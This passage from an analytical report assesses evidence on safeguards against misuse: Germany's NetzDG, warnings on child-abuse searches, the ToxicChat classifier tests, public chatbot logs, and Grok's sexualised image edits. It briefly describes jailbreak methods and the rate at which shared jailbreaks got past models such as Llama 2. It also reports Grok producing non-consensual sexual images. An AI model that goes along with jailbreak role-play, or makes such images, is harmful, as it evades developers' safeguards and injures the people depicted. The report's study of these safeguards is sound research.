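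Because of the timing, other causes are still possible. The study treats the law as active from 1 October 2017, a week after a federal election in which the AfD became the third-largest party. Platforms had until the end of the year to introduce the complaint procedures, so any effect in that first quarter would mean that platforms or their users had acted early. The researchers argue that an effect of the election should have varied with the number of AfD voters in a town, not the number of AfD followers on Facebook. Among towns with equal numbers of followers, those with more AfD voters saw incidents rise relative to the others. Any other explanation would therefore have to account for a fall in attacks where the party had many followers online and a rise where it had many voters. The researchers also rule out the end of the refugee crisis, because arrivals had slowed more than a year earlier.

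This argument makes a simple rival explanation unlikely, but it also shows that something else was affecting hate crime more strongly at the same time. On the study's scale, the rise associated with AfD votes was about four times as large as the fall associated with followers. That larger change makes the estimate of the fall easier to distort.

*Fanning the Flames of Hate* (Müller and Schwarz, 2021) uses Facebook and internet outages, whose timing was unrelated to local politics, to argue that social media contributed to attacks on refugees. This makes it more plausible that reducing online hate would reduce attacks, but the study doesn't test the law's effect.

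### Germany against other countries

To estimate a national effect, Jiménez Durán and colleagues built a synthetic control, a weighted average of hate crime figures from 21 other countries. They chose the weights so that the average closely followed Germany's rate from 2009 to 2016. From 2018 to 2020, Germany had about 250 fewer hate crimes a year than the synthetic control, or 0.03 fewer per 10,000 people. Germany's rate in 2016 was 0.18 per 10,000.

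To judge whether chance could explain the gap, the researchers treated each of the other countries as if it had passed the law and calculated its gap in the same way. Counting only falls, Germany's stood out the most, which gives a p-value of 1 in 22, or 0.045. If rises count too, four of the other countries had gaps that stood out at least as much as Germany's, and the p-value is 5 in 22, or 0.227. Counting only falls is defensible because the researchers expected a fall, but the result with rises included is weak evidence that the law had an effect.

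Lithuania makes up 55% of the synthetic Germany. Dropping it hardly changes the estimated effect, but dropping one of the other countries cuts the effect by about half. Ending the comparison in 2019, before the pandemic, makes the effect larger and clearer. Every version gives an estimated fall, from 0.014 to 0.097 per 10,000 people. The comparison therefore adds something to the evidence from the towns, but the figure of 250 is very rough.

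### What people saw and what they could post

Jiménez Durán and colleagues conclude that the law affected both the people who wrote hateful posts and the people who read them. When a platform deletes a post calling for an attack, its author loses an audience, and potential attackers lose a source of encouragement and a way to find each other. Some users may also have posted less for fear of prosecution. The researchers say they can't separate these effects, but they found that incidents fell more where local AfD followers had posted more, and that the fall was also linked to the number of followers, even after allowing for how much they posted.

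The researchers suspect that the law made attacks harder to coordinate, since its estimated effect was twice as large for incidents with several attackers as for incidents with one. But they knew the number of attackers for only 9% of incidents. Group attacks were more common than single-attacker ones in that 9%, so an equal percentage fall in both would produce a larger estimate for group attacks. Threatening language, which might be a sign of coordination, did not fall in AfD followers' tweets about refugees. There is better evidence that the law did not work by improving attitudes to refugees. In a large household survey, social media users' attitudes did not improve relative to other people's between 2016 and 2018.

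*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two randomised trials with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods. Filtering reduced the offensive content that people saw but did not change how they behaved. This is only a hint that the German law reduced hate crime partly by means other than changing what people read, because quarrels between neighbours are very different from organised attacks on refugee homes.

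If the NetzDG prevented attacks mainly by breaking up audiences and keeping conspirators apart, its success gives little reason to expect an AI model's refusals to prevent attacks, because refusals do neither of those things.

### Using the design for AI

The method may be more useful for AI than the finding. It needs a rule that requires safeguards only of some services or in some places. Developers often build safeguards into a model that they offer worldwide, so a national rule could change the model everywhere and leave researchers with no unaffected group for comparison. The NetzDG had a milder form of this problem because companies first checked a reported post against their own rules and could delete it worldwide if it broke them. If a post broke German law but not their rules, they blocked it only in Germany. A rule that covered only AI services above a certain size would avoid this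 problem, if researchers could find out how many people in each town had used those services before the rule took effect.

Someone other than the developer must also record the harm. For fraud or fake sexual images, that could be the police, banks or victims' organisations. Company reports are a poor substitute. The University of Mannheim's *Data-driven Analysis of Hate Speech on German Twitter* reports that three years after the NetzDG passed, the German government lacked the data to assess the quality of platforms' removal decisions. Ideally, the count would cover all cases of a harm, including those with no known link to AI, so that it included cases involving people who had switched to an open-weight model. But models may play a part in only a few of the cases, so even a large effect on those few could be hard to see.

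The harm must also be common. The German study had 10,080 incidents. If a country records only 100 cases a year, chance alone will typically move the number by about 10, enough to hide a 10% fall. Fraud is common enough for such a study, but attacks with biological weapons are too rare.

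## Warnings and blocks on searches for child abuse material

Search engines are more like chatbots than forums or social networks are, because a person makes a private request instead of posting to an audience. The system can answer the request, show a warning or return nothing. Much of the research on these warnings concerns searches for child sexual abuse material, which is illegal to view in many countries.

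A search company can make child abuse material harder to find by removing it from the results. It can also try to deter people by telling them that what they are looking for is illegal. Companies often do both at once, so it is hard to tell which one worked.

### Search volumes after 2013

In July 2013 the British prime minister called on Google and Microsoft to stop their search engines from leading people to child abuse material. That November both companies said they were removing it from their indexes, filtering results and showing warnings in response to certain searches.

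*Web-based child pornography* (Steel, 2015) measured the change with Google Trends, a public tool that shows how a search term's popularity changes over time. It tracked 72 English terms that people mostly used to look for child abuse material, and 100 terms for adult pornography as a baseline. From July 2013 to the following summer, searches for child abuse material fell by 67%, while searches for adult pornography held steady. On Yandex, a Russian search engine that had not introduced similar measures, searches for child abuse material did not change.

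The adult searches make it unlikely that people had lost interest in pornography or stopped using Google. The Yandex figures suggest that they didn't move to the most obvious alternative, but Steel could not rule out that they moved to file-sharing programs or anonymous networks.

The fall began in July, but Google's warning dates only from November, according to *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (Umbach, Hunt and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Google researchers. Something else must explain the first four months. The prime minister's demand made international news, which may have frightened people, or the companies may have begun blocking before they announced it. Steel's paper dates the new controls to mid-2013 in one place and to November in another.

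The 67% drop is also an average across terms, each measured relative to its own past volume. A rare term therefore counted as much as a common one, and the total number of searches may have fallen by more or less than 67%. Some people may have switched to other terms, since about a fifth of the most popular terms in 2014 were different from those in 2009. Steel compiled the list in 2014, so it could include new terms, but it excluded any term that also had common innocent uses.

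Even if the companies caused the whole fall in searches, the search volumes don't show how much of it came from blocking and how much from warnings. People who find nothing have less reason to search again, whether or not they see a warning.

### The decoy-website trials

Researchers, most of them in Australia, built a functioning men's fitness website to isolate the effect of warnings. They used social media advertisements to attract young Australian men to the site, which carried an advertisement for a fake pornography site. When visitors clicked on that advertisement, a program randomly sent them either straight to the fake site's front page or to a full-screen warning. The researchers counted how many clicked "enter" on the front page. Those who did saw a message that the site was down for maintenance.

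The researchers could not legally or ethically offer child abuse material, so they used substitutes. *Effects of automated messages on internet users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2021) used advertisements for pornography with adult women who looked younger. *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues, 2022) used an offer of free pornography to anyone who uploaded a sexual picture of a woman, with a warning that sharing such pictures of people who look under 18 is a crime. *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2024) used the first kind of advertisement again and tested messages offering confidential help and a deterrent message.

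| Trial | People | Tried to enter without a warning | Tried to enter after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 419 | 73% | 48% to 62%, depending on the message |
| 2022 | 528 | 60% | 43% (text), 38% (text and animation) |
| 2024 | 474 | about 75% | 35% to 47%, depending on the message |

The study chose at random which visitors saw a warning, so those who saw none show what the others would probably have done without one. None of the visitors knew they were in an experiment. Its results are much better evidence of cause than a fall in search volumes.

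However, warned visitors had to click past the warning before they could click "enter", an extra step that unwarned visitors didn't have. In the 2022 trial, 215 of the 426 warned visitors got past the warning, and 79% of those 215 then tried to enter, compared with 64% of the unwarned visitors who reached the same page. The warning screen evidently turned away the less eager visitors, but some of them may have left because of the extra step rather than the message.

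In the 2021 trial, every warning added the same extra screen, so the effect of the wording can be roughly separated from the effect of the screen. Without a warning, 27% of visitors turned back, compared with 38% who saw the least effective message, which was about harm, and 52% who saw the message that viewing the material may be illegal and lead to arrest. A message that police may trace users worked about as well. If the wording of the harm message deterred nobody, the extra screen accounts for 11 percentage points and the mention of illegality for another 14. Each group had only 65 to 100 people, so both estimates are very uncertain.

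CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that reviews crime prevention programmes, rates the warnings "Effective" based on the first two trials. In those trials, the warnings prevented clicks on a decoy site, but the researchers could not see whether a man who turned back gave up or opened another pornography site instead. Someone who clicks on an advertisement while reading about bodybuilding is also probably less determined than someone who searches for child abuse material.

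### The reThink evaluation

In February 2021, Pornhub's UK site began showing a warning on searches that its owner, Aylo, associated with child abuse material. In March 2022 it added reThink, a chatbot with prewritten answers that pointed people to Stop It Now, an anonymous helpline run by the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a British charity. *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) examined records up to August 2023, by which time the site had shown about 4.4 million warnings.

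The evaluation's best-known finding is that 82% of the sessions with a warning had only one. The Lucy Faithfull Foundation presents this as cause and effect on its *Chatbot* page, saying that one warning was "enough to deter" users in 82% of sessions. But the evaluation has no data from before the warning was introduced, so nobody knows how many of these sessions would have contained only one search for abuse material anyway. If 75% would have, for example, the warning prevented further such searches in 7 sessions out of 100. Sessions with a single warning contained 25 searches on average, which suggests that many of these users were mainly looking for something else.

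The figures also count sessions rather than people. Aylo tracked sessions with a file stored in the browser, so someone who returned in a private window or on a phone counted as a new session. One person who searched for child abuse material on three devices could look like three people who had each stopped after a single warning.

The share of searches that triggered a warning fell over the two years, but without earlier data it is unclear how much of this was due to the warning. There is a somewhat better test of the chatbot, because Pornhub switched it off for four weeks in July 2023 and left the warning in place. For every 100,000 searches on the site, the number that triggered a warning was

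- 101 in July 2021, with the warning alone;
- 80 in July 2022, with the warning and the chatbot;
- 88 in July 2023, with the warning alone again.

The drop between the first two periods could be part of the general decline. The rise in 2023 went against that decline, so it is better evidence that the chatbot had been helping. But Pornhub had also changed the wording of the warning in May and June. After the chatbot returned in August, the rate was no different from that of the original warning-only period, which is evidence against a large effect. Scanlan and colleagues caution that these last periods were short.

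Few people sought help. The chatbot appeared about 2.8 million times and led to 1,656 requests for information and 490 visits to the Stop It Now website. The helpline also identified 68 calls and chats that the warning or chatbot had probably prompted. Some of these callers were panicking that they were on a watch list or would go to jail. Others wanted the helpline to remove the warning.

Scanlan and colleagues acknowledge that some users may have concluded that Pornhub did not have the material and looked for it elsewhere. Pornography users do readily visit other sites, at least for legal material. The Independent's *Nearly half of Britons watch porn on unregulated sites* reports a poll in which nearly 45% of UK users had visited sites without age checks since the checks became compulsory.

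### Changing the words of a warning

Google now shows its warning for about 20 million searches a month, some of them by people looking for news stories. Until February 2025, the warning mostly gave instructions for reporting illegal material. Google then rewrote it in several countries to stress the consequences of looking for such material and to offer links to confidential help.

Umbach and colleagues studied whether people who made one flagged search made another in the same session. They used difference-in-differences to compare nine countries that received the new message with five where Google filtered the results without any warning. The new message reduced the share of sessions with a second flagged search by 3.8 percentage points (95% range 2.6 to 5.0).

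That is the effect of better wording, beyond any effect of the old warning. In the five comparison countries, Google in effect filtered results without showing a warning. If it introduced a warning in some of those countries before others, it could measure how much a warning adds to filtering alone. But it still could not tell from its records whether someone gave up after seeing the message or switched to an anonymous browser.

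Changing the wording of warnings on Ahmia, a search engine for the dark web, made no detectable difference to searches for child abuse material. The dark web is a part of the internet designed to hide its users' identities. Ahmia refuses these searches and shows a warning instead. For *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking*, Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues (2026) rotated nine messages over 70 days. Every message with a persuasive theme, such as the law or harm to children, led more people to click on a link to a self-help programme than a neutral message did. But the share of searches that triggered a warning was about the same whichever message Ahmia showed.

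Threats of arrest may have had little effect because users knew they were hard to trace. The experiment was also poorly suited to detecting deterrence. Ahmia does not track individuals, and on most days everyone saw the same message, which changed the next day. If a message stopped someone from searching for a week, the search counts for other messages would have fallen too.

### Added difficulty, deterrence and silent filters

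Unlike a block, which makes an act harder, a warning reminds people that the act is illegal and that someone may have noticed. Panicked calls to the helpline suggest that this reminder affects people, as do the different results for different messages in the 2021 trial. Warnings can also work without causing fear, since offers of help also turned many visitors away in the 2024 trial.

An AI filter that silently blocks a request works only through the first mechanism. The user learns that this attempt failed, and may assume that the model didn't understand or wasn't capable. An ordinary refusal is somewhere in between. Users learn that the model won't help, but not necessarily that they have asked for something illegal or that the developer keeps a record.

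A block works only on the service that uses it, but someone who has read a warning that an act can lead to arrest may remember it on other sites too. In the formula for the reduction in misuse, a block raises *b*, the share of people whom the model stops. A warning might also lower *d*, the share of those people who get equal help elsewhere, but none of these studies measured whether it does.

Warnings may also be less suitable for other kinds of misuse. Looking for child abuse material is widely known to be criminal, but a question about a toxin could come from a student, and a threatening message would often reach people who mean no harm. Users must also believe the threat. A company that hosts a chatbot can plausibly say it keeps records and reports crimes, but someone running an open-weight model at home knows the developer isn't watching, much as Ahmia's users know they are hard to trace.

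Determined people may ignore even a credible warning. Most of the offenders interviewed for *Pathways and Prevention for Indecent Images of Children Offending* had never seen an online warning, and those who had seen one carried on. But interviews with offenders miss anyone a warning stopped in time, so they can't show how often warnings fail. Umbach and colleagues add that Google's warning doesn't reach more skilled users who search on the dark web or exchange files directly. The people it reaches are probably closer to the novices AI safeguards have the best chance of stopping.

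Nobody appears to have published a trial of such warnings in an AI product. Most platforms that already use them have not publicly evaluated them, according to Ó Ciardha and colleagues. An AI developer could run a better trial than was possible on Pornhub, because many chatbot users have accounts. It could randomly assign users who make a flagged request to a silent block, a plain refusal or a refusal with a warning, then count each account's flagged requests over the following months. All three groups would have their requests blocked, so any difference between them would come from the message.

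## ToxicChat: moderation classifiers tested on chatbot conversations

A service has to recognise a harmful message before it can block or warn anyone. Social media companies had spent years building classifiers to do this, and by 2023 some chatbots were using them too. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, 2023) tested such classifiers on messages that people had typed to a chatbot, and most missed the great majority of the toxic ones.

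### What a classifier learns from posts

To train a toxicity classifier, people label thousands of posts as toxic or not. A program then adjusts itself until its scores, from 0 to 1, match the labels as well as possible. The labels don't include reasons, so the scores come to depend on whatever best separates the two groups. In social media posts, that is largely vocabulary, such as swear words, slurs and insults. The service using the classifier then chooses a threshold and acts on posts that score above it.

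Lin and colleagues tested four existing classifiers. Perspective, a widely used tool from Google and its sister company Jigsaw, was trained on comments from sites such as Wikipedia. ToxDectRoberta was trained on tweets, and HateBERT on over a million posts from communities that Reddit had banned. OpenAI's moderation tool was trained mostly on public collections of social media posts, but also on messages to OpenAI's services.

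### Ten thousand messages to Vicuna

The messages came from the public demo of Vicuna, an open-weight chatbot. Lin and colleagues took a random sample of opening messages from two weeks in spring 2023 and kept those in English. To save work, they labelled 4,668 messages as harmless because Perspective gave them very low toxicity scores. Four of the researchers labelled the rest, with two reading each message and discussing any disagreement. Of the 10,166 messages in the final collection, 7.1% were toxic, including the 1.75% that were jailbreaks.

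The table gives each classifier's precision, which is the share of flagged messages that really were toxic, and its recall. F1 combines the two into one score out of 100:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

It is high only if both are high. The last three rows show one small language model, RoBERTa, after training on three different collections.

| Classifier | Main training material | Precision | Recall | F1 | Jailbreaks caught |
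|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | Online comments | 90.9% | 2.7% | 5.3 | 1.2% |
| OpenAI's tool | Social media, OpenAI's services | 84.3% | 11.7% | 20.6 | 10.5% |
| ToxDectRoberta | Tweets | 75.9% | 22.4% | 34.6 | 8.1% |
| HateBERT | Banned Reddit communities | 6.3% | 77.3% | 11.6 | 60.5% |
| RoBERTa | Online comments | 57.1% | 19.0% | 28.4 | 4.7% |
| RoBERTa | Conversations with older chatbots | 59.5% | 46.7% | 51.6 | 32.3% |
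| RoBERTa | Half of the ToxicChat messages | 75.9% | 68.7% | 72.1 | 83.5% |

Perspective was almost always right when it flagged a message, but it caught fewer than 3 in 100 toxic messages. HateBERT caught most of them, but only by flagging nearly every message. Less than 7.1% of the messages it flagged were toxic, so picking messages at random would have been at least as precise.

Perspective's result depends heavily on the threshold. Lin and colleagues used 0.7, as its website recommended. To set aside harmless messages, however, they used a threshold of about 0.04, which missed only one of 48 toxic messages in a trial of 720. Perspective's scores therefore contained useful information about chatbot messages. But at the lower threshold it would have flagged about 40% of all messages, and roughly five in six of those would have been harmless.

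The RoBERTa rows are the best evidence that the training material caused the poor scores, because all three use the same model. Its F1 was 72.1 when it was trained on about 5,000 chatbot messages, compared with 28.4 when it was trained on online comments. Some of that gain probably came from learning the habits of the four labellers, who labelled both the training and test messages.

### An insult and a polite request

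Two sentences about a stolen lunch illustrate the problem:

- "Whoever took my sandwich is a disgusting, pathetic thief."
- "Could you please explain how to take a colleague's sandwich from the office fridge without anyone noticing?"

A classifier trained on posts would probably flag the complaint and pass the request, which contains no rude words. The request is harmful because of what the answer would help someone do, unlike an insulting post, which is harmful because of its wording.

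Jailbreaks are even harder for such classifiers to detect. Many use friendly wording to ask the model to play a character who has no rules. Lin and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the chatbot's replies, which might reveal a jailbreak, as well as on users' messages, but its F1 rose only from 72.1 to 72.6.

People also insult chatbots, but a moderation tool can't easily distinguish this from a request for insulting material. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) checked 223 messages that OpenAI's tool had flagged for harassment or hate but a list of hostile phrases had missed. Only 8% were hostile to the chatbot. Most of the others were requests for it to write something toxic, such as a racist joke.

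Relying on vocabulary also causes classifiers to flag harmless text, such as "How to kill a mosquito", because it contains a violent word. To discourage this, Qwen (2025), the AI team of the Chinese company Alibaba, trained its classifier on pairs of similar sentences, such as a question about making a bomb and one about making a cake.

### How much of the gap has closed

Most newer safety classifiers are language models trained further on labelled requests and answers. *Opir* (Stepanov and Smechov, 2026) traces this approach to Meta's Llama Guard in 2023. Developers such as Anthropic now also train classifiers for their own models.

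Qwen and *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) both tested several of these classifiers on ToxicChat. *Safety Reconstructed* also measured how often each classifier flagged harmless requests that look harmful, like the one about the mosquito.

| Classifier | F1, Qwen's test | F1, Lek and colleagues' test | Harmless look-alikes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 51.3 | 51.2 | 7% |
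| WildGuard (Allen Institute for AI) | 70.8 | 70.6 | 23% |
| NemoGuard (Nvidia) | 75.6 | 76.8 | 20% |
| ShieldGemma 27B (Google) | 72.9 | 30.2 | 2% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict setting | 68.9 | 68.9 | 20% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose setting | 82.8 | not tested | not tested |
| LLaDA-Guard (Lek and colleagues) | not tested | 77.6 | 12% |

The best off-the-shelf classifier in 2023 had an F1 of 34.6. The best newer scores are 77.6 and 82.8, which close about two-thirds and three-quarters of the gap to a perfect 100. Both are also higher than the 72.1 RoBERTa scored after training on ToxicChat itself. But ToxicChat has been public since 2023, and some developers don't disclose their training data, so a few of these classifiers may have been trained on the test messages.

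An F1 score of 100 is probably unattainable, because the labels are partly a matter of opinion. In the trial round, the four researchers agreed 96% of the time, but only 7% of the messages were toxic. If two people each mark 7% of messages as toxic and disagree about 4% of all messages, their F1 measured against each other is a little over 70.

Much of the remaining gap depends on what counts as harmful. Qwen3Guard sorts messages into safe, unsafe and controversial. Its strict setting treats controversial messages as unsafe, and its loose setting treats them as safe. Switching between them changes its score by 14 points. Qwen's averages use the better setting for each test, but a company choosing a setting in advance wouldn't know which would score better. *CourtGuard* (2026) found another source of disagreement in an audit of ToxicChat's labels. If a user tries a jailbreak and the model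 refuses, the request is harmful but the outcome is safe, so a classifier that judges the outcome appears to have made a mistake.

A classifier's score also depends on how researchers run it. ShieldGemma 27B scored 72.9 in one test and 30.2 in the other, presumably because the two teams set it up differently.

Even the better classifiers react to fragments of text. When Lek and colleagues took a request that mentioned credit card details and moved those words elsewhere in the sentence, some classifiers reversed their verdicts. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes a newer approach, in which the classifier is given a written policy and reasons about each message. OpenAI reports that the larger of the two released models was right 46% of the time in an internal test that counted an answer only if it was right under every policy at once.

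A service may have to check every message, so which classifiers it can use depends partly on how fast they run. Stepanov and Smechov found that their smallest classifier took about 9 milliseconds to check a long message, while Qwen3Guard took about 91. But their smallest classifier did far worse on ToxicChat.

Content moderation tools have therefore needed heavy rebuilding for use on chatbot conversations, though the basic method is still to label examples, train a program on them and choose a threshold. Researchers are also losing the best-known of the original tools, Perspective API, whose *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service.

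### Three public chat logs

Moderation tools are also the usual way to estimate how much misuse occurs. AI companies rarely release their users' conversations, so outside researchers depend on a few public collections.

*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) offered free access to OpenAI's models on a website that required no account, in return for permission to publish the conversations. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) published a million conversations from the Vicuna demo and Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare models. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gathered conversations that users of five commercial chatbots had made public through a sharing link.

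OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat, 3.08% in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 2.9% in ShareChat. These figures don't establish that WildChat's users misuse chatbots twice as much as other people do.

The collections attracted different people. Zhao and colleagues suspect that anonymity drew users to WildChat who wanted conversations they would avoid on a site that requires registration. Links to WildChat also circulated on several subreddits. Heavy users are overrepresented, according to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), and a few of them can greatly affect message counts. One jailbreak for writing erotica appears 3,903 times in WildChat but came from only 211 internet addresses.

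Chatbot Arena's visitors came partly to test models, and some models drew more hostile visitors than others. Zeng and colleagues found that the share of conversations with harassing or hateful user messages ranged from 0.5% for one model to 7.2% for another. The gap between models was widest in users' opening messages, which people wrote before any reply could provoke them.

ShareChat has the opposite bias. Yan and colleagues found the links through the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages, so the collection contains only conversations that someone was willing to share. People seldom publish a conversation that embarrasses or incriminates them. The rate also varied by product, from 1.3% of user messages on Perplexity, which people mainly use for search, to 4.0% on Grok.

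The figure for LMSYS-Chat-1M is also imprecise. Zhao and colleagues calculated it from a sample of 1,000 examples, so its margin of error is about one percentage point. Zeng and colleagues reported a figure of 3.65% for the full set of 1.5 million English user messages.

### What the tool counts

Most of the flagged messages are sexual. In WildChat the share is 89%, and much of this is presumably erotic fiction, which may break a company's rules without harming anyone. Without the sexual messages, the rate of flagged messages drops to about 0.7% in WildChat and about 1.1% among the English messages in LMSYS-Chat-1M, so WildChat no longer has the higher rate.

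The other categories in these two collections are harassment, hate, violence and self-harm. A polite request for a phishing email fits none of them, so the tool could miss it even if it worked perfectly.

It doesn't work perfectly, and its errors change the total. The share of messages that a tool flags is

flagged share = true share × recall ÷ precision

Human readers found 7.1% of the messages in ToxicChat toxic. OpenAI's moderation tool caught only 11.7% of those (its recall), and 84.3% of the messages it flagged were toxic (its precision), so it would have flagged about 1% of all messages. OpenAI has since updated the tool, so these numbers can't be used to correct later figures. Still, a flagged rate of 3% could come from a true rate well above or below 3%.

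The totals are uncertain. Detoxify, a second toxicity classifier, flagged 8.12% of WildChat's user messages. Only 3.73% were flagged by both tools, while 10.46% were flagged by at least one. Zhao and colleagues checked some of the messages that only one tool had flagged and judged most of them toxic, which suggests that each tool missed many toxic messages.

### What chat logs can say about misuse

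Public logs are good evidence of how people phrase harmful requests and which jailbreaks they share, and they give researchers realistic attacks to test. Zheng and colleagues tried 50 jailbreak conversations from their collection on several models. Llama 2, which Meta had trained to refuse, gave a flagged answer to 16% of them, compared with 66% for Vicuna, which had no such training. Since every model faced the same attacks, differences between their users can't explain the gap. But the test covered only 50 attacks, and the same imperfect tool flagged the answers.

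Logs that cover a long enough period can also reveal a change in safeguards. In WildChat, the share of toxic answers fell sharply after June 2023, which Zhao and colleagues attribute mainly to an update of OpenAI's models on 27 June. This is plausible, but there was no comparison group, and the mix of users could also have changed.

None of these logs can show how common misuse is, because none is a random sample of chatbot use. More data doesn't solve this. WildChat now has 4.8 million conversations and runs to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) excluded 677,000 of them, from 3,099 internet addresses, from its analysis. It also warns that an address doesn't reliably identify a person.

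The rarest and most serious misuse is the least likely to appear in these datasets. WildChat's users had to agree twice that their conversations might be published, which would put off someone planning an attack. When a dangerous question does appear, the text seldom shows whether the user meant to act on the answer.

The logs also don't record where blocked users went next, though WildChat may include some people who had been blocked elsewhere. It offered OpenAI's models without requiring an OpenAI account, so someone OpenAI had banned could have kept using them there. Zhao and colleagues had no record of why people chose their site.

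## Grok's image editing and the restrictions of January 2026

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has its own account on X, formerly Twitter. A user could reply to a stranger's photograph with a request such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok would post the altered picture underneath. Conversations with a chatbot are usually private, but around New Year 2026 Grok posted millions of its answers on X, so outsiders could count them.

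AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from a European non-profit, notes that people could misuse Grok's image editing with simple requests, without a jailbreak. X tightened the safeguards within days. The case therefore provides a baseline with almost no safeguards, which OpenAI's comparison of GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 lacks.

### The surge and the restrictions

In late December X added a tool that let users edit any picture on the site with one click, without asking the person who had posted it, according to Ynetnews' *'Grok can put a bikini on anything'*. On 31 December Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini that Grok had made. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), found that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million,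 14 times as many, in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January. Both totals include harmless images.

X brought in its first restriction on the night of 8 January. Grok's account began telling users that only paying subscribers could generate and edit images, which had been free with daily limits, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). TechSpot (2026) reports that the paywall stopped free users only when they made requests in public replies. They could still edit images on X's desktop site, or by pressing and holding a picture in X's app, and nothing changed in the separate Grok app.

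On 14 January X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. X also said, in the same statement quoted by DW, that it would stop users from generating such pictures with Grok on X in countries where they are illegal. Grok's own website and app were again exempt.

By then several governments had acted. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater (Mann, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*, 2026). Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok by 12 January, and California's attorney general announced an investigation on 14 January. Later that month the European Commission began examining whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok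 to its platform, according to Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026). Ofcom had still not made a final decision in October (The News International, *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*, 2026).

### Counting the images

Four analyses estimated how many of Grok's images were sexual. Bouchaud's *Grok Unleashed* (2026), written for AI Forensics, used 20,000 images collected without filtering by content. Conger and colleagues examined 525,000 images but don't explain how they chose them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, drew a random sample of 20,000. Genevieve Oh, a social media researcher, analysed the images that Grok posted in 24 hours.

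| Count | Period | What counted | Share of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | at least 41% |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Anyone in a sexual position, in underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual | 65% |
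| Oh | 5 to 6 January | Sexually suggestive or undressed images | 85% |

AI models did most of the sorting. Bouchaud used Google's Gemini and checked 100 images by hand. In a sample that size, a share near one half has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the check could reveal a bad classifier but not a slightly inaccurate one. Conger and colleagues used one model to find images of women and another to identify the sexual ones, then reviewed a selection themselves. The second was apparently OpenAI's moderation tool, which their article links to.

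The CCDH extrapolated from its sample to all the images Grok had posted in the period. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the figures, which work out as

12,995 ÷ 20,000 × 4.62 million = 3.0 million

With a random sample of this size, chance alone would move the estimated total by only about 30,000 in either direction. The estimate for children is less certain. The CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in the sample, which scales up to about 23,000, with a 95% range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Classifier mistakes also matter more for such a rare category. If a classifier wrongly put one in every 1,000 other images in this category, about 20 of the 101 would be mistakes, unless someone checked the results by hand.

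Conger and colleagues estimated at least 1.8 million sexualised images, 1.2 million fewer than the CCDH estimated. Sampling error is far too small to explain the gap. The CCDH included men and children and covered two more days, while the newspaper deliberately used a conservative method.

Neither total is a count of pictures made without consent. The Ars Technica article *Asking Grok to delete fake nudes may force victims to sue* points out that the CCDH didn't examine the requests or the original photographs, so it couldn't tell whether a picture was already sexual before Grok edited it. heise online's *Analyses* nevertheless describes all two to three million as sexualised deepfakes. Many probably were, since 97.5% of the replies that called on Grok in Bouchaud's data came from someone other than the person who wrote the original post, though these included ordinary questions as well as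 requests for images.

The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026) reports that Oh found about 6,700 sexual images an hour. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, gives the same number as the total for the whole 24 hours, which makes the rate look 24 times lower.

### What changed after the restrictions

The best evidence on the paywall also comes from Oh. Her figures in WIRED's *Grok Is Being Used to Mock and Strip Women* (2026) show a fall of about 80%, from more than 7,700 sexualised images an hour two days before X introduced the paywall to more than 1,500 an hour at about the time it began.

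The paywall could account for a fall of this size by itself. AI Forensics found that verified users, who are mostly paying subscribers, had made 22% of Grok's images before the paywall and virtually all of them afterwards. If those users had continued as before and everyone else had stopped, the number of images would have fallen by 78%. The close match may be partly coincidence, because the 22% covers images of every kind and some free users probably subscribed to continue. WIRED also doesn't give the exact hours that the figure of 1,500 covers.

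A second change is harder to attribute to the paywall. AI Forensics found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half in late December to below 10% on 13 and 14 January. A paywall reduces the number of images, but there is no obvious reason it would change the mix so much, unless subscribers wanted very different pictures from other users. A filter is a more likely cause. X didn't announce its block on editing real people until 14 January, but it may have switched the filter on earlier. Copyleaks' *Follow-Up* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells AI detection, reported on 6 January that X seemed to be limiting some requests.

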